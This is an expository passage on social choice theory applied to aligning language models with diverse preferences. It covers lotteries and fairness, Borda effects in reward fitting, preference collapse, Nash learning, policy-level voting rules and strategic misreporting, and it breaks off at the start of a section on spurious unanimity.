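Diamond's judgment conflicts with the independence axiom. Take any lotteries p, q and r and any probability α above zero. One mixture gives p with probability α and r otherwise, and a second gives q with probability α and r otherwise. Under independence, a group prefers p to q exactly when it prefers the first mixture to the second. Suppose p gives the kidney to Bo, q and r both give it to Ann, and α is one half. The first mixture is then the coin toss, and the second gives Ann the kidney for certain. A group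 that is indifferent between giving the kidney to Bo and giving it to Ann must therefore also be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving it to Ann outright.

The sure-thing principle leads to the same result. Both plans give Ann the kidney if the coin lands heads, so only tails can matter. If it lands tails, the plans differ only in which of two people with equal claims gets the kidney.

The Pareto principle does not bear on the choice, since Ann prefers the outright award and Bo prefers the coin toss. People can therefore side with Diamond and still respect every unanimous preference. But even a weak form of the independence axiom conflicts with ex ante fairness, meaning fairness in people's prospects. Fudenberg and Levine showed this in 2012 with a model of a single coin flip, according to *Social preferences and expected utility* (2023).

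People have reasons besides fairness for drawing lots. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said the crew should have drawn lots, both because this was the fairest method and because it guarded against "partiality and oppression". The first reason conflicts with independence, but someone who maximizes expected utility can accept the second, since preventing abuse has good results.

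But fairness cannot be all that matters here. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes the philosopher John Broome's view that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if that is nothing. By that standard, throwing the kidney away would be perfectly fair. The coin toss is attractive because it also puts the kidney to use. Broome's *Selecting people randomly* (1984) argues that a utilitarian approach cannot adequately explain when fairness calls for random selection.

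### Harsanyi's defense of expected utility for groups

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for society have to meet "higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. Harsanyi (1978) called the axioms behind expected utility inescapable for policy decisions. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) recounts Sen's answer that a higher standard of rationality need not include independence. It adds that one of Harsanyi's axioms gives the group exactly the same attitude to risk as its members. Under that axiom, a hospital board could never be more cautious with patients' lives than the patients themselves, though a higher standard might well require more caution. Harsanyi's appeal to rationality doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether a rational group may care how it reaches a result.

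Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If one of two people must go to war, and the government always drafts the one with green eyes, the draft is in a sense already a lottery, because eye color is a matter of chance.

Epstein and Segal reply that a coin toss is an improvement only when the group is indifferent between the two outright choices. A society that already treats eye color as the draw is no longer indifferent, so it has no reason to draw again. They also respond with an imaginary case in which organ transplants carry no risk or cost. When someone's kidney failed, the government could force a randomly chosen healthy person to swap kidneys with the patient. Utilitarians would be indifferent to this policy, since one person suffers either way. Epstein and Segal can reject it, because the illness was itself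 a draw among people with equal prospects, and a second draw would overturn the result.

Their answer is consistent, but it leaves open which accidents count as fair lotteries. If people's claims were equal before birth, then always giving the kidney to Ann could count as the result of a lottery over who would be Ann. Anyone who relies on Diamond's argument needs a separate view about when people's claims were equal.

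### Counting unfairness as part of the outcome

Broome proposed keeping expected utility and describing the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss for a kidney is a different outcome from never being given a chance at it. Suppose the unfairness of getting no chance lowers Bo's utility by 0.2. Giving the kidney directly to Ann then yields 1 for her and −0.2 for him, a total of 0.8, which is less than the coin toss's expected total of 1. Independence still holds, because the two plans no longer have the same outcome when the coin lands heads.

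This reply accounts for the fact that people resent unfair treatment apart from what they lose by it. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that Diamond's judgment requires a careful description of outcomes, but they object that this alone doesn't establish how to redescribe them, or whether anyone can do so without contradiction. For example, Harsanyi's theorem requires the group to rank every lottery over outcomes, including one in which "Bo loses a fair toss" is certain, but a toss that Bo is certain to lose isn't fair. Redescribing outcomes also risks emptying the axioms of content, because with enough freedom to redescribe, any pattern of choices can satisfy them.

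In practice, developers cannot include the 0.2 in a reward that scores responses one at a time, because the response that gives Ann the kidney is the same whether or not Bo had a chance. To include it, the reward would also have to depend on the policy's probability of giving the kidney to each person.

### Epstein and Segal's quadratic welfare function

Epstein and Segal take the opposite approach and give up independence for the group, while keeping it for individuals. They also keep the Pareto principle, and require that the group's ranking not jump when probabilities change slightly. In place of independence they put two conditions:

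- Mixture symmetry: if the group is indifferent between p and q, it doesn't matter which of them gets the larger probability in a lottery between the two. A one-third chance of p and a two-thirds chance of q is as good as the reverse.
- Randomization preference: if the group is indifferent between p and q, but one person prefers p and another prefers q, then a fair coin toss between them is strictly better than either.

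They prove that a group meets all these conditions exactly when it ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities:

W = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ is person i's expected utility, and the constants aᵢⱼ and bᵢ reflect further ethical judgments. W must rise whenever anyone's expected utility rises. If two different lists of utilities give the same W, the list halfway between them must give a higher W.

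For two people treated alike, one version is W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂, where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. Giving the kidney to Ann scores λ, and the coin toss scores 0.5 + 0.5λ, which is always higher. If λ were 1, W would be the square of the sum, and the ranking would be utilitarian again. If λ is 0, W is twice the product of the two expected utilities. If Ann gets the kidney with probability α, that product is α(1 − α). It is 0 if either person is certain to get the kidney, 2/9 if their chances are one third and two thirds, and 1/4 if their chances are equal.

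The value of λ matters more when one person would benefit more than the other. Suppose the kidney is worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Bo, on a scale that lets us compare their benefits. With λ at 0, the best plan is still a fair coin toss, however large Ann's advantage. With λ at 0.05, she gets about a two-thirds chance. With λ at 0.1 or above, she is certain to get the kidney. The theorem doesn't determine λ, so a group that adopts this function still has to decide how much total benefit it would give up for more equal chances.

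The ranking by product also depends on where the utility scales start, unlike the ranking by sum. The product is 0 whether Ann gets the kidney or nobody does, even though Ann prefers to get it. Epstein and Segal avoid this flaw by using scales on which every outcome is above zero, but the choice of scale can still change the ranking. An option worth 0.4 to each person beats giving Ann the kidney outright by 0.16 to 0. If we add 1 to every utility, giving Ann the kidney wins by 2 to 1.96.

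Randomization preference states Diamond's judgment as an axiom, so the theorem gives people who reject that judgment no reason to accept it. But the theorem does show that a complete ranking can include the judgment and still respect unanimity. This weakens Harsanyi's suggestion that only expected utility is orderly enough for public decisions.

### Treating a chance as a good

One can also defend the coin toss by holding that a chance of getting the kidney is itself good for the person who has it. If an even chance is worth 0.6 to each of them, the coin toss is worth 1.2 in total, while giving the kidney to one of them outright is worth 1. The group can then still add up its members' gains, as long as it adds the values of their prospects instead of their expected utilities.

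Bradley and Stefánsson defend this view by suggesting that chances, like money, have diminishing value, so going from no chance to an even chance benefits a person more than going from an even chance to certainty. Their evidence is that people tend to prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. A bet with unknown odds is a gamble over what chance of winning one has, and someone for whom chances have diminishing value would prefer a known chance equal to the average.

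They also give a general test for when a coin toss is better than giving the good outright to one person. Suppose $100 can go to Ann or Bo. Let c be the sure amount that each of them considers as good as an even chance of $100. Let e be the amount for which the group considers both having e as good as one having $100 and the other nothing. By the Pareto principle, the coin toss is as good as both having c, so the group prefers it exactly when c is greater than e. If Ann and Bo are neutral about risk, c is $50, and a group that dislikes inequality might set e at $40, which makes the coin toss better. But if they dislike risk enough for c to be $40, and the group is neutral about inequality, e is $50 and the outright award is better.

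When c and e are equal, the group is indifferent, as the sure-thing principle requires. *Social preferences and expected utility* similarly concludes that an individual who cares about equal prospects can satisfy the expected utility axioms only if a selfish dislike of randomization offsets the social preference for it.

The argument therefore depends on how risk affects people. Some philosophers and economists favor rank-dependent utility theory, in which a risk-averse person gives less weight to the chance of a better outcome. If that weight is the square of the probability, an even chance of the kidney is worth 0.25 to each person. The coin toss then has a total value of 0.5, half the value of giving the kidney to one person outright.

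Awkwardly, uneven odds may produce the highest total if chances lose value at different rates for Ann and Bo. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this in theory but would usually keep the odds even, because planners seldom know enough about people's attitudes to risk and because adjusting the odds to fit those attitudes would encourage people to become less cautious.

They also hold that a chance is good for people whether or not they want it. The fairness argument seems to need this claim, since Bo would otherwise lose his right to a fair chance if he didn't care about chances. But the claim makes the value of a chance an ethical judgment, which developers could not simply learn from annotators' preferences.

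### Why not toss the coin again?

Suppose the coin lands in Ann's favor. The hospital can now give her the kidney or toss again. Another toss would give Ann and Bo equal chances from this point on, so by Diamond's reasoning it seems the hospital should toss again. The same would be true after every toss, and nobody would ever get the kidney. A group that reasons like this is dynamically inconsistent, meaning it makes a plan and then abandons it even though nothing unexpected has happened.

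The economist Mark Machina proposed a solution for individuals who violate independence. According to *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility*, he argued that people's later preferences should take account of the risks they have already borne, so that their later choices match their plans. Epstein and Segal apply this rule to groups. After the first toss, the hospital should judge each option as part of the whole plan, including the even chance Bo had of winning that toss. If it gives Ann the kidney now, each person's overall chance is one half, and the product is 0.25. If it tosses again, Ann's overall chance falls to one quarter and Bo's rises to three quarters, and the product is about 0.19. The hospital should therefore stop after one toss.

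Epstein and Segal also give an example with compensation. A group has one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. To maximize the product of expected utilities, the group tosses a coin for the health and gives each person one unit of money. Each then has an expected utility of 7, and the product is 49.

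Suppose Ann wins the health. If the group now applies the product afresh, the plan scores 12 × 2 = 24, but giving all the money to Bo scores 10 × 3 = 30, so the group takes Ann's money away. Under Machina's rule, the group also counts the branch in which Bo would have won. Its function becomes u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, where u₁ is Ann's utility and u₂ is Bo's. The original plan then scores 172 and the revision 156, so Ann keeps her money. Her utility has the larger weight because the branch that didn't happen was better for Bo.

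Critics can reply that only what can still happen should matter, a view decision theorists call consequentialism. Applied at every step, this view rules out a concern for ex ante fairness. But most people who toss a coin to settle a dispute consider the matter closed when it lands, and the loser has no new claim to a chance. Machina's rule explains why, but a group that follows it must keep track of past lotteries and agree on which ones count.

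Experimental evidence suggests that people do not generally follow Machina's rule. In a laboratory study by the economists Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, the most common pattern was to choose the option that was fair ex ante, then switch to the one that was fair ex post. For example, one household might already hold ten tickets for a prize when a participant hands out ten blue ones. If a second household gets all the blue tickets, both have an equal chance of winning. But when participants learn that the winning ticket is blue, most want to divide the blue tickets equally between the households.

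The researchers also examined the plans people made in advance and how much they wanted ways to commit themselves. They concluded that people most commonly had a stable preference for applying a simple fairness rule at each point. If so, many participants were not failing to follow a plan they endorsed. This doesn't show that switching is right, but a group that refuses to toss again may have to justify its refusal.

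### What the objection implies for the order of merging

Developers can address Diamond's objection with or without merging policies. If they optimize one policy for Ann and another for Bo, an even mixture of the two is exactly the coin toss. They can get the same result without optimizing separately, by maximizing the product of expected utilities over all policies.

| Plan | Expected utilities | Sum | Product of expected utilities | Expected product of utilities |
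|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the good to Ann | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Give the good to Bo | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Give each half, if the good can be divided | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Because the kidney cannot be divided, maximizing the product of expected utilities leads to a coin toss. Developers choose this welfare function before optimization, and it determines the odds, so they need only one policy and don't have to set the odds themselves. If they instead mix finished policies, someone has to set the odds, and a 90–10 mixture would have a product of only 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the coin toss.

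The objection does count against summing rewards outcome by outcome. When two responses have the same summed reward, an optimizer may always choose the same one. A KL penalty would make it produce both, but in the same proportions as the reference model. If the reference model favored Ann nine times out of ten, the fine-tuned model would too, and Bo's chance would depend on an accident of earlier training.

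*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) proposes a weighted utilitarian planner who chooses at random, and presents this as doing what Diamond argues for. Such a planner gives Bo a chance, but the weighted sum itself would not protect that chance, because a planner who also ranks lotteries by a weighted sum would accept replacing the coin toss with an outright award to Ann.

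Maximizing the product also leads to a good compromise, as does applying the smaller-of-the-two rule to expected returns. If the shared assistant can give response C, worth 0.7 to each person, C scores 0.49, while an even mixture of the separately optimized policies scores 0.25. Anyone who wants Ann and Bo to have fair prospects should accept C. But as with the smaller-of-the-two rule, no single reward on responses ranks policies this way, so standard fine-tuning on one fixed reward cannot directly maximize the product.

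### Fair outcomes

A coin toss gives two people equal prospects but does not improve ex post fairness, which concerns the outcomes people actually get. Whichever way the coin lands, one person gets the kidney and the other gets none, so the expected product in the table is 0, the same as for an outright award. The last row shows the difference between equal prospects and equal outcomes most clearly. If the good were an hour of help, dividing it equally would have the same product of expected utilities as tossing a coin for the whole hour, but only the equal division would leave the two people equally well off.

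People who care about equal outcomes would therefore plan differently from the start. In the example with health and money, they would plan to give both units of money to whoever lost the toss, since 30 is more than 24. Machina's rule forbids this transfer when the original aim was equal prospects.

They may also have to overrule everyone involved. If C were worth only 0.01 to each person, its expected product would be 0.0001, which is still higher than the coin toss's 0. A group that maximized the expected product would therefore impose C, even though Ann and Bo would both much prefer the coin toss, which gives each of them an even chance of 1.

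The conflict is less serious when the same choice arises many times. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) uses repetition to justify fairness in expectation. If Ann and Bo toss a coin for each of 100 equally valuable goods, there is about a 96% chance that each wins between 40 and 60. If they toss for a single kidney, the loser has no later tosses to make up for the loss.

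## Mixtures of policies and votes over policies

When developers fit one reward to comparisons from people who disagree, they are in effect counting votes, and the fitting method determines how those votes count. They can also preserve the disagreement by training several policies and choosing among them later, or they can use people's rewards to rank whole policies instead of single responses.

### The voting rule inside a fitted reward

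The standard method fits the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response y a score r(y) and predicts that people will prefer y to another response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when y's score is higher by 1.

In the ideal case, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, or Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers a response to a random alternative. The survey by Halpern and colleagues gives a short proof. At the best fit, no small change to any score improves the fit, so the model's average predicted win rate for each response y equals the real one, which is y's Borda score. The predicted win rate depends only on a response's score and rises with it, so a response with a higher Borda score also has a higher fitted score. Ernst Zermelo found the underlying equality in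 1929 while working on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the result for language models.

A majority can prefer another response to the Borda winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a color. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. A color gets one point each time a person ranks it above another color, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people prefer blue.

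The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from this population. It answered "red" almost every time. When they removed green from the options, the same method produced a model that answered "blue". Everyone ranks green directly below red, so green acts like a slightly worse copy of red and raises red's score. Such copies are common because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Developers who record only which response the majority preferred in each pair get a different rule, Copeland's, which counts how many majority contests a response wins and would put blue first.

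Borda scores also don't measure how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit from reading about it and 20% each gain 50. The average gain is 9.2, but the comparisons favor leaving the grant out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons alone. The Borda ranking does match it if people's departures from the average reward are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, as long as that distribution isn't too unusual.

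### From a small majority to near-uniform behavior

Suppose 70% of users want direct answers and 30% want answers with caveats. A perfectly fitted reward scores direct answers higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Fine-tuning can turn this modest gap into almost total dominance. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β) and rescales. The odds of a direct answer are therefore the reference model's odds times (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). If the reference model gives both kinds of answer equally often, the majority's answer has these probabilities:

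| β | 51/49 population | 70/30 population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.99% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this formula and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse and stresses that it can happen even when the reward represents people's preferences perfectly, so better data would not prevent it. A strong penalty also has a drawback, because it preserves the reference model's tendencies. If that model gives direct answers 10% of the time and 70% of users want them, the best policy at β = 1 gives them only 21% of the time.

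Both groups change the penalty. Xiao and colleagues replace it with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, a split of exactly 70/30 in this example. Their measure of the gap between the model's behavior and the preferences the reward represents fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on the smaller OPT-1.3B.

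Slocum and colleagues set the strength of the entropy bonus separately from the pull toward the reference model. This allows a fully proportional model, but they found that full proportionality lowered quality and that a setting between proportional and standard worked best. They suggest that label errors may be one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in their dataset, and much of this disagreement may have been noise. If 30% of annotators misread a question, a proportional model would give their answer 30% of the time, even though that answer doesn't represent anyone's views.

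Fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's behavior. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that outputs are sometimes more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset. The formula describes a perfectly optimized policy, but real training may stop well short of it.

### Several rewards, each with its own policy

Developers can also learn several rewards from a divided population. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a small ensemble of weighted rewards whose votes match the population's. If 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, rewards with 70% of the total weight should score that response higher. Developers then fine-tune one policy for each reward. They can show users a response from every policy, pick the policy that fits a user's stated preference,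 or use a mixture of policies by choosing one at random in proportion to its weight.

The method needs several annotators for each pair of responses, but it doesn't require information about who gave which answer or which group they belong to. The researchers fit the first reward to the share of annotators who chose each response. They then compute the gap between those shares and the ensemble's votes, train the next reward on that gap, and readjust the weights.

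One reward per annotator would match the votes perfectly, but would be impractical. Finding a perfectly matched ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with the exact shares known, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. An approximate match requires far fewer rewards. The researchers prove that the number needed for a mean squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the number of annotators.

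They also prove that developers can remove the most eccentric rewards without losing too much accuracy. This guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot, because a reward counts as eccentric only if it disagrees with annotators several times as often as the best single reward does. In one of their datasets, only 63% of annotators side with the majority on average. Even the best reward disagrees with annotators at least 37% of the time, so no reward can disagree three times as often, since that would be more than 100% of the time.

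The researchers tested the method on four datasets, training up to eight rewards on each from the language model Llama-3-8B. They compared the ensembles' error with the lowest error any single reward could achieve. On a pair that splits people 70/30, a single reward has to give its whole vote to one side, so its squared error is at least 0.3², or 0.09. Ensembles of two to four rewards had an average error below this limit on new prompts, and the improvement leveled off at around six rewards. The rewards also ranked responses differently. The researchers used these rankings in place of fine-tuned policies, so the results are stronger evidence about the rewards' votes than about how a finished mixture would behave.

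An ensemble can match people's pairwise choices perfectly and still get their favorites wrong. Ann ranks the shared assistant's three responses A, C, B, and Bo ranks them B, C, A, so they split evenly on every pair. An ensemble of two equally weighted rewards that rank the responses C, A, B and B, A, C also splits evenly on every pair. But its two policies would give only C and B, so Ann would never get A. Pairwise comparisons alone can't distinguish these two populations. To find people's favorites, developers would have to ask them directly or have them choose from larger sets.

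### Majority cycles and Nash learning

Majority votes can also go in a circle. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues give an example with three people:

- The first ranks red, then blue, then green.
- The second ranks green, then red, then blue.
- The third ranks blue, then green, then red.

Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The Borda scores are tied, so which color gets the highest reward depends on small accidents of training. After standard fine-tuning on this population, Gemma always answered "green".

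They recommend a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities that no rival policy can beat on average. If we draw one color from the lottery and one from any rival, a random person is at least as likely to prefer the lottery's color as the rival's. Let r, b and g be the probabilities of red, blue and green. Against a rival that always gives red, the lottery wins when it draws green and loses when it draws blue, so g must be at least b. Similarly, r must be at least g against a rival that always gives blue, and b must be at least r against one that always gives green. All three conditions hold only if each probability is one third. If the majorities differ in size, each color's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

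Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy toward this lottery without fitting a reward. The policy competes against versions of itself, and its score is the chance that people prefer its response. In the experiment with the cycle, a method of this kind gave each color about 33% of the time. With the five people who disagreed about red and blue, it almost always gave blue.

A maximal lottery randomizes to settle cycles, not to share responses among groups in proportion to their size. If one response beats every other by a majority, it gets all the probability. So if 70% of a population prefers direct answers and 30% does not, Nash learning would always give direct answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that with two responses, both Nash learning and reward fitting without a penalty serve only the larger group, however small its lead.

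The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a different advantage of Nash learning. Suppose everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and people prefer the better of two responses with probability σ(η × the difference in reward). Methods can then be compared by the ratio of the highest achievable average reward to the learned policy's average reward, in the worst case over all populations. When η is large, this ratio is at most about η/2 for Nash learning, and no method that gets one comparison per annotator can guarantee a smaller one. For the Borda winner, the worst-case ratio is at least about η. At η = 20, the guarantee for Nash learning still allows a policy that achieves only about a tenth of the best average reward.

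### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues apply voting rules to whole policies for systems that act over many steps. There are infinitely many policies, and nobody can list them all in order of preference, so the researchers treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time the system spends taking each action in each state. Together, the points form a solid with flat faces.

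A stakeholder's expected return is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so a flat cut separates the policies they like less than a given policy from those they like more. The policy's rank for that stakeholder is the share of the volume on the worse side. Tripling Ann's rewards doesn't move any of the cuts, so the ranks stay the same, and this method doesn't require choosing a scale for each stakeholder's rewards, as summing them would.

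For a single request from Ann and Bo, the policies form a triangle with "always A", "always B" and "always C" at its corners. With C again worth c to each person, the ranks are:

| Policy | Ann's and Bo's ranks, c = 0.7 | Total | Ann's and Bo's ranks, c = 0.4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 0.36 and 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.58 and 0.58 | 1.17 |
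| Always C | 0.70 and 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.80 |

The Borda rule for policies maximizes the total rank. A second rule, max-quantile, maximizes the lowest rank. Both choose C when it is a good compromise and the fair coin when it isn't. When c is 0.4, the coin and always giving A have the same sum of rewards, but the coin has a higher total rank. The rules apply before the search for the final policy, so they can find C, unlike a mixture of Ann's and Bo's separate policies.

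Alamdari and colleagues prove that, for any number of stakeholders, some policy ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of all policies for every stakeholder. The policy at the center of mass of the solid representing all policies achieves this, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. No higher guarantee is possible in general. Because this choice doesn't take stakeholders' preferences into account, an algorithm instead searches for the policy whose lowest rank among stakeholders is as high as possible.

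Another rule gives each group veto power in proportion to its size. For example, a group with 60% of the people can block a policy if they all prefer the same 40% of policies to it. The researchers show that some policy always survives every veto, up to a small tolerance, and that an algorithm can find one efficiently.

Other voting rules are harder to compute. Finding the policy that the most people rank first is NP-hard, and so is finding one that comes reasonably close to that number of first-place votes. If people approve every policy above a certain rank, finding the most approved policy is NP-hard for cutoffs above 7/8 but easy for cutoffs up to 1/e, where some policy has everyone's approval. The paper leaves open how hard the Borda rule is to compute, but proves that a policy everyone ranks at q or higher gets at least a fraction q of the highest possible Borda total.

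In the researchers' simulation, a system can inspect only one of five warehouses at a time. Stakeholders care about different warehouses, and a random number scales each stakeholder's penalties for incidents. One version has five stakeholders, one for each warehouse. The table shows the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, and the geometric mean, both calculated from the stakeholders' returns after rescaling them to between 0 and 1.

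| Rule | Gini index | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of returns | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Highest minimum return | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The test favors rules that ignore scale, because the scales are random and the measures remove them. If larger penalties reflected greater harm, giving them more weight could be right. The ranks also depend on how the designer lists the actions. If the assistant could word B in two ways, more of the possible policies would be good for Bo. A given return would then rank lower for him, so the max-quantile rule would give him more. The volumes would also be hard to estimate for a language model, because it has a vast number of possible responses.

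### Random dictatorship and the incentive to exaggerate

Some methods of combining values give people a reason to misstate what they want. When c is 0.7, the sum of truthful rewards favors C, which gives Ann 0.7. If she reports three times her true rewards, the sum favors A, and she gets 1. If Bo does this and Ann doesn't, B wins and Ann gets 0. If both do it, C wins again, but either of them could then gain by reporting nine times their true rewards instead of three.

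Fixing everyone's scale from 0 to 1 prevents this tactic, but people can still misreport how they rank the options. In the example with five people, red wins on Borda points although three people prefer blue. If those three falsely rank red last, red falls to 4 points, green rises to 5, and blue wins with 6. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators who understand the rule could shape a model in this way through their labels and the comparisons they choose to provide.

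A random dictatorship removes the incentive to lie. It picks one person at random and does what that person likes best, so each response gets a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. A mixture of separately optimized policies, weighted by the size of each group, does the same. Lying can't help anyone, because a person's answer matters only if that person is picked, and then telling the truth gets them the best result. Exaggerating has no effect, since only the favorite counts.

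The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that random dictatorships are essentially the only rules under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting their ranking. The result covers rules that turn people's rankings of at least three options into a lottery over those options, and that never choose an option that everyone ranks below some other option. Some people may have a larger chance of being the dictator than others.

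A random dictatorship protects against lying, but it can leave everyone worse off. At c = 0.7, it never gives C, so Ann and Bo each get an average of 0.5 instead of 0.7. It also gives a group with 1% of the population its favorite response 1% of the time, even if everyone else finds that response appalling. And it protects only against false rankings, so someone who registers twice still doubles their chance of selection.

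Developers who have only comparisons can't run a random dictatorship, because comparisons don't always reveal people's favorites. Kim and colleagues propose an approximation. They compare each response with every alternative in turn and record the smallest share of people who prefer it. This is an upper limit on the share who rank it first. They then give each response a probability proportional to its limit. In the five-person example, the limits are 0.6 for blue, 0.4 for red and 0 for green, which match the true shares of first choices. In Ann and Bo's case, every response has a limit of 0.5, so C gets a one-third chance although it is nobody's favorite.

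The researchers tested this method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. People preferred its choice to a random movie 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard reward fitting and 77% for Nash learning. But it gave every movie at least 49% of its proportional share, while each of the other two methods gave no chance to at least one movie that was somebody's favorite. The researchers prove that part of this trade-off is unavoidable, because no rule can always give every group some fixed part of its proportional share and also always choose a response that beats every other by a majority. Under a variant of the method that leans slightly toward the majority, a group that strategically misreported its preferences could raise its favorite's probability by about 0.001 on average, compared with 0.012 under Nash learning and 0.061 under standard reward fitting.

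### Mixtures in a 70/30 population

Consider again the population in which 70% of users want direct answers and 30% want caveats. If the assistant can't tell them apart, a mixture produces more mismatches than always serving the majority:

| Policy | Majority mismatched | Minority mismatched | All users mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| 70/30 mixture | 30% | 70% | 42% |
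| Even mixture | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The 42% is the sum of majority users who get caveats (0.7 × 0.3) and minority users who don't (0.3 × 0.7). If every mismatch is equally bad, the assistant should always answer directly. If a mismatch is more than 7/3 times as bad for the minority as for the majority, it should always add caveats. A mixture is never strictly best when mismatches are combined in a weighted sum.

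The case for the mixture is that every group is served some of the time. A rule that maximizes the product of all users' chances of a match chooses the 70/30 mixture, so people who think everyone deserves a fair chance may accept the extra 12 percentage points of mismatches. This case is weaker if a good compromise exists. A direct answer followed by one sentence of caveats might satisfy nearly everyone, but two policies that are each optimized for a single group might not produce it. Mixing also makes little sense for questions of fact, because if 30% of people believe something false, a proportional assistant would repeat it 30% of the time.

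The assistant can often ask which style a user prefers, or learn it from earlier conversations, which removes all the mismatches. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this approach, partly because mismatches accumulate. A user may be in the minority on formality, level of detail and style at once. If 30% of users were in the minority on each of these, independently, a model that always followed the majority would fully suit only 34% of users.

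Showing users several responses also reduces mismatches. If the assistant draws two answers independently from the 70/30 mixture and the user picks one, mismatches fall from 42% to 21%. If it always shows one of each kind, they fall to zero. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy that offers k responses to choose from can achieve a win rate of k/(k + 1), compared with one half for the Nash learning policy. Drawing more responses from the Nash learning policy does not achieve this. In the 70/30 case, every additional response would be another direct answer.

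Giving each user a personalized answer has limits. Developers may have little data about any one person, and a model that always agrees with its user can reinforce that user's existing views. Personalization also doesn't settle conflicts between a user and other people whom the answer affects, such as an author whose work the user wants to copy.

When everyone must live with the same decision, people can state their preferences perfectly and still want incompatible things. A hospital has one rule for allocating hearts, a household has one thermostat, and an inspector can visit only one warehouse at a time. If the decision recurs, the group can take turns, giving the minority its way three times in ten without randomizing. If the decision happens only once, a mixture gives the minority a 30% chance of getting its way, and the group has to decide whether that chance is worth a greater risk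 of disappointing the majority.

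## Spurious unanimity: agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

So far, Ann and Bo have disagreed about which responses are good, but not about what the responses would lead to. People who also disagree about the facts may all favor the same action for reasons that contradict each other. It is then unclear whether a group, or a system acting for it, should respect their agreement.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the problem with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. We can call them Carl and Dan and simplify the numbers. Each man values winning at 1, losing at −2 and not fighting at 0, and each gives himself a 90% chance of winning. Each therefore expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 from the duel, so both want to fight. (In the original, losing is worth −5 and each man is at least 85% confident.)

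They cannot both be right, because the chances of winning they give themselves add up to 180%. Suppose they agreed that Carl would win with probability p. Carl's expected utility from the duel would then be 3p − 2, and Dan's would be 1 − 3p. Carl would want to fight only if p were above 2/3, and Dan only if it were below 1/3, so no shared belief could make both want the duel. This conclusion doesn't require comparing Carl's utilities with Dan's.

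Under the Pareto principle, however, the group must rank the duel above no duel, because both men prefer it.

### Mongin's argument

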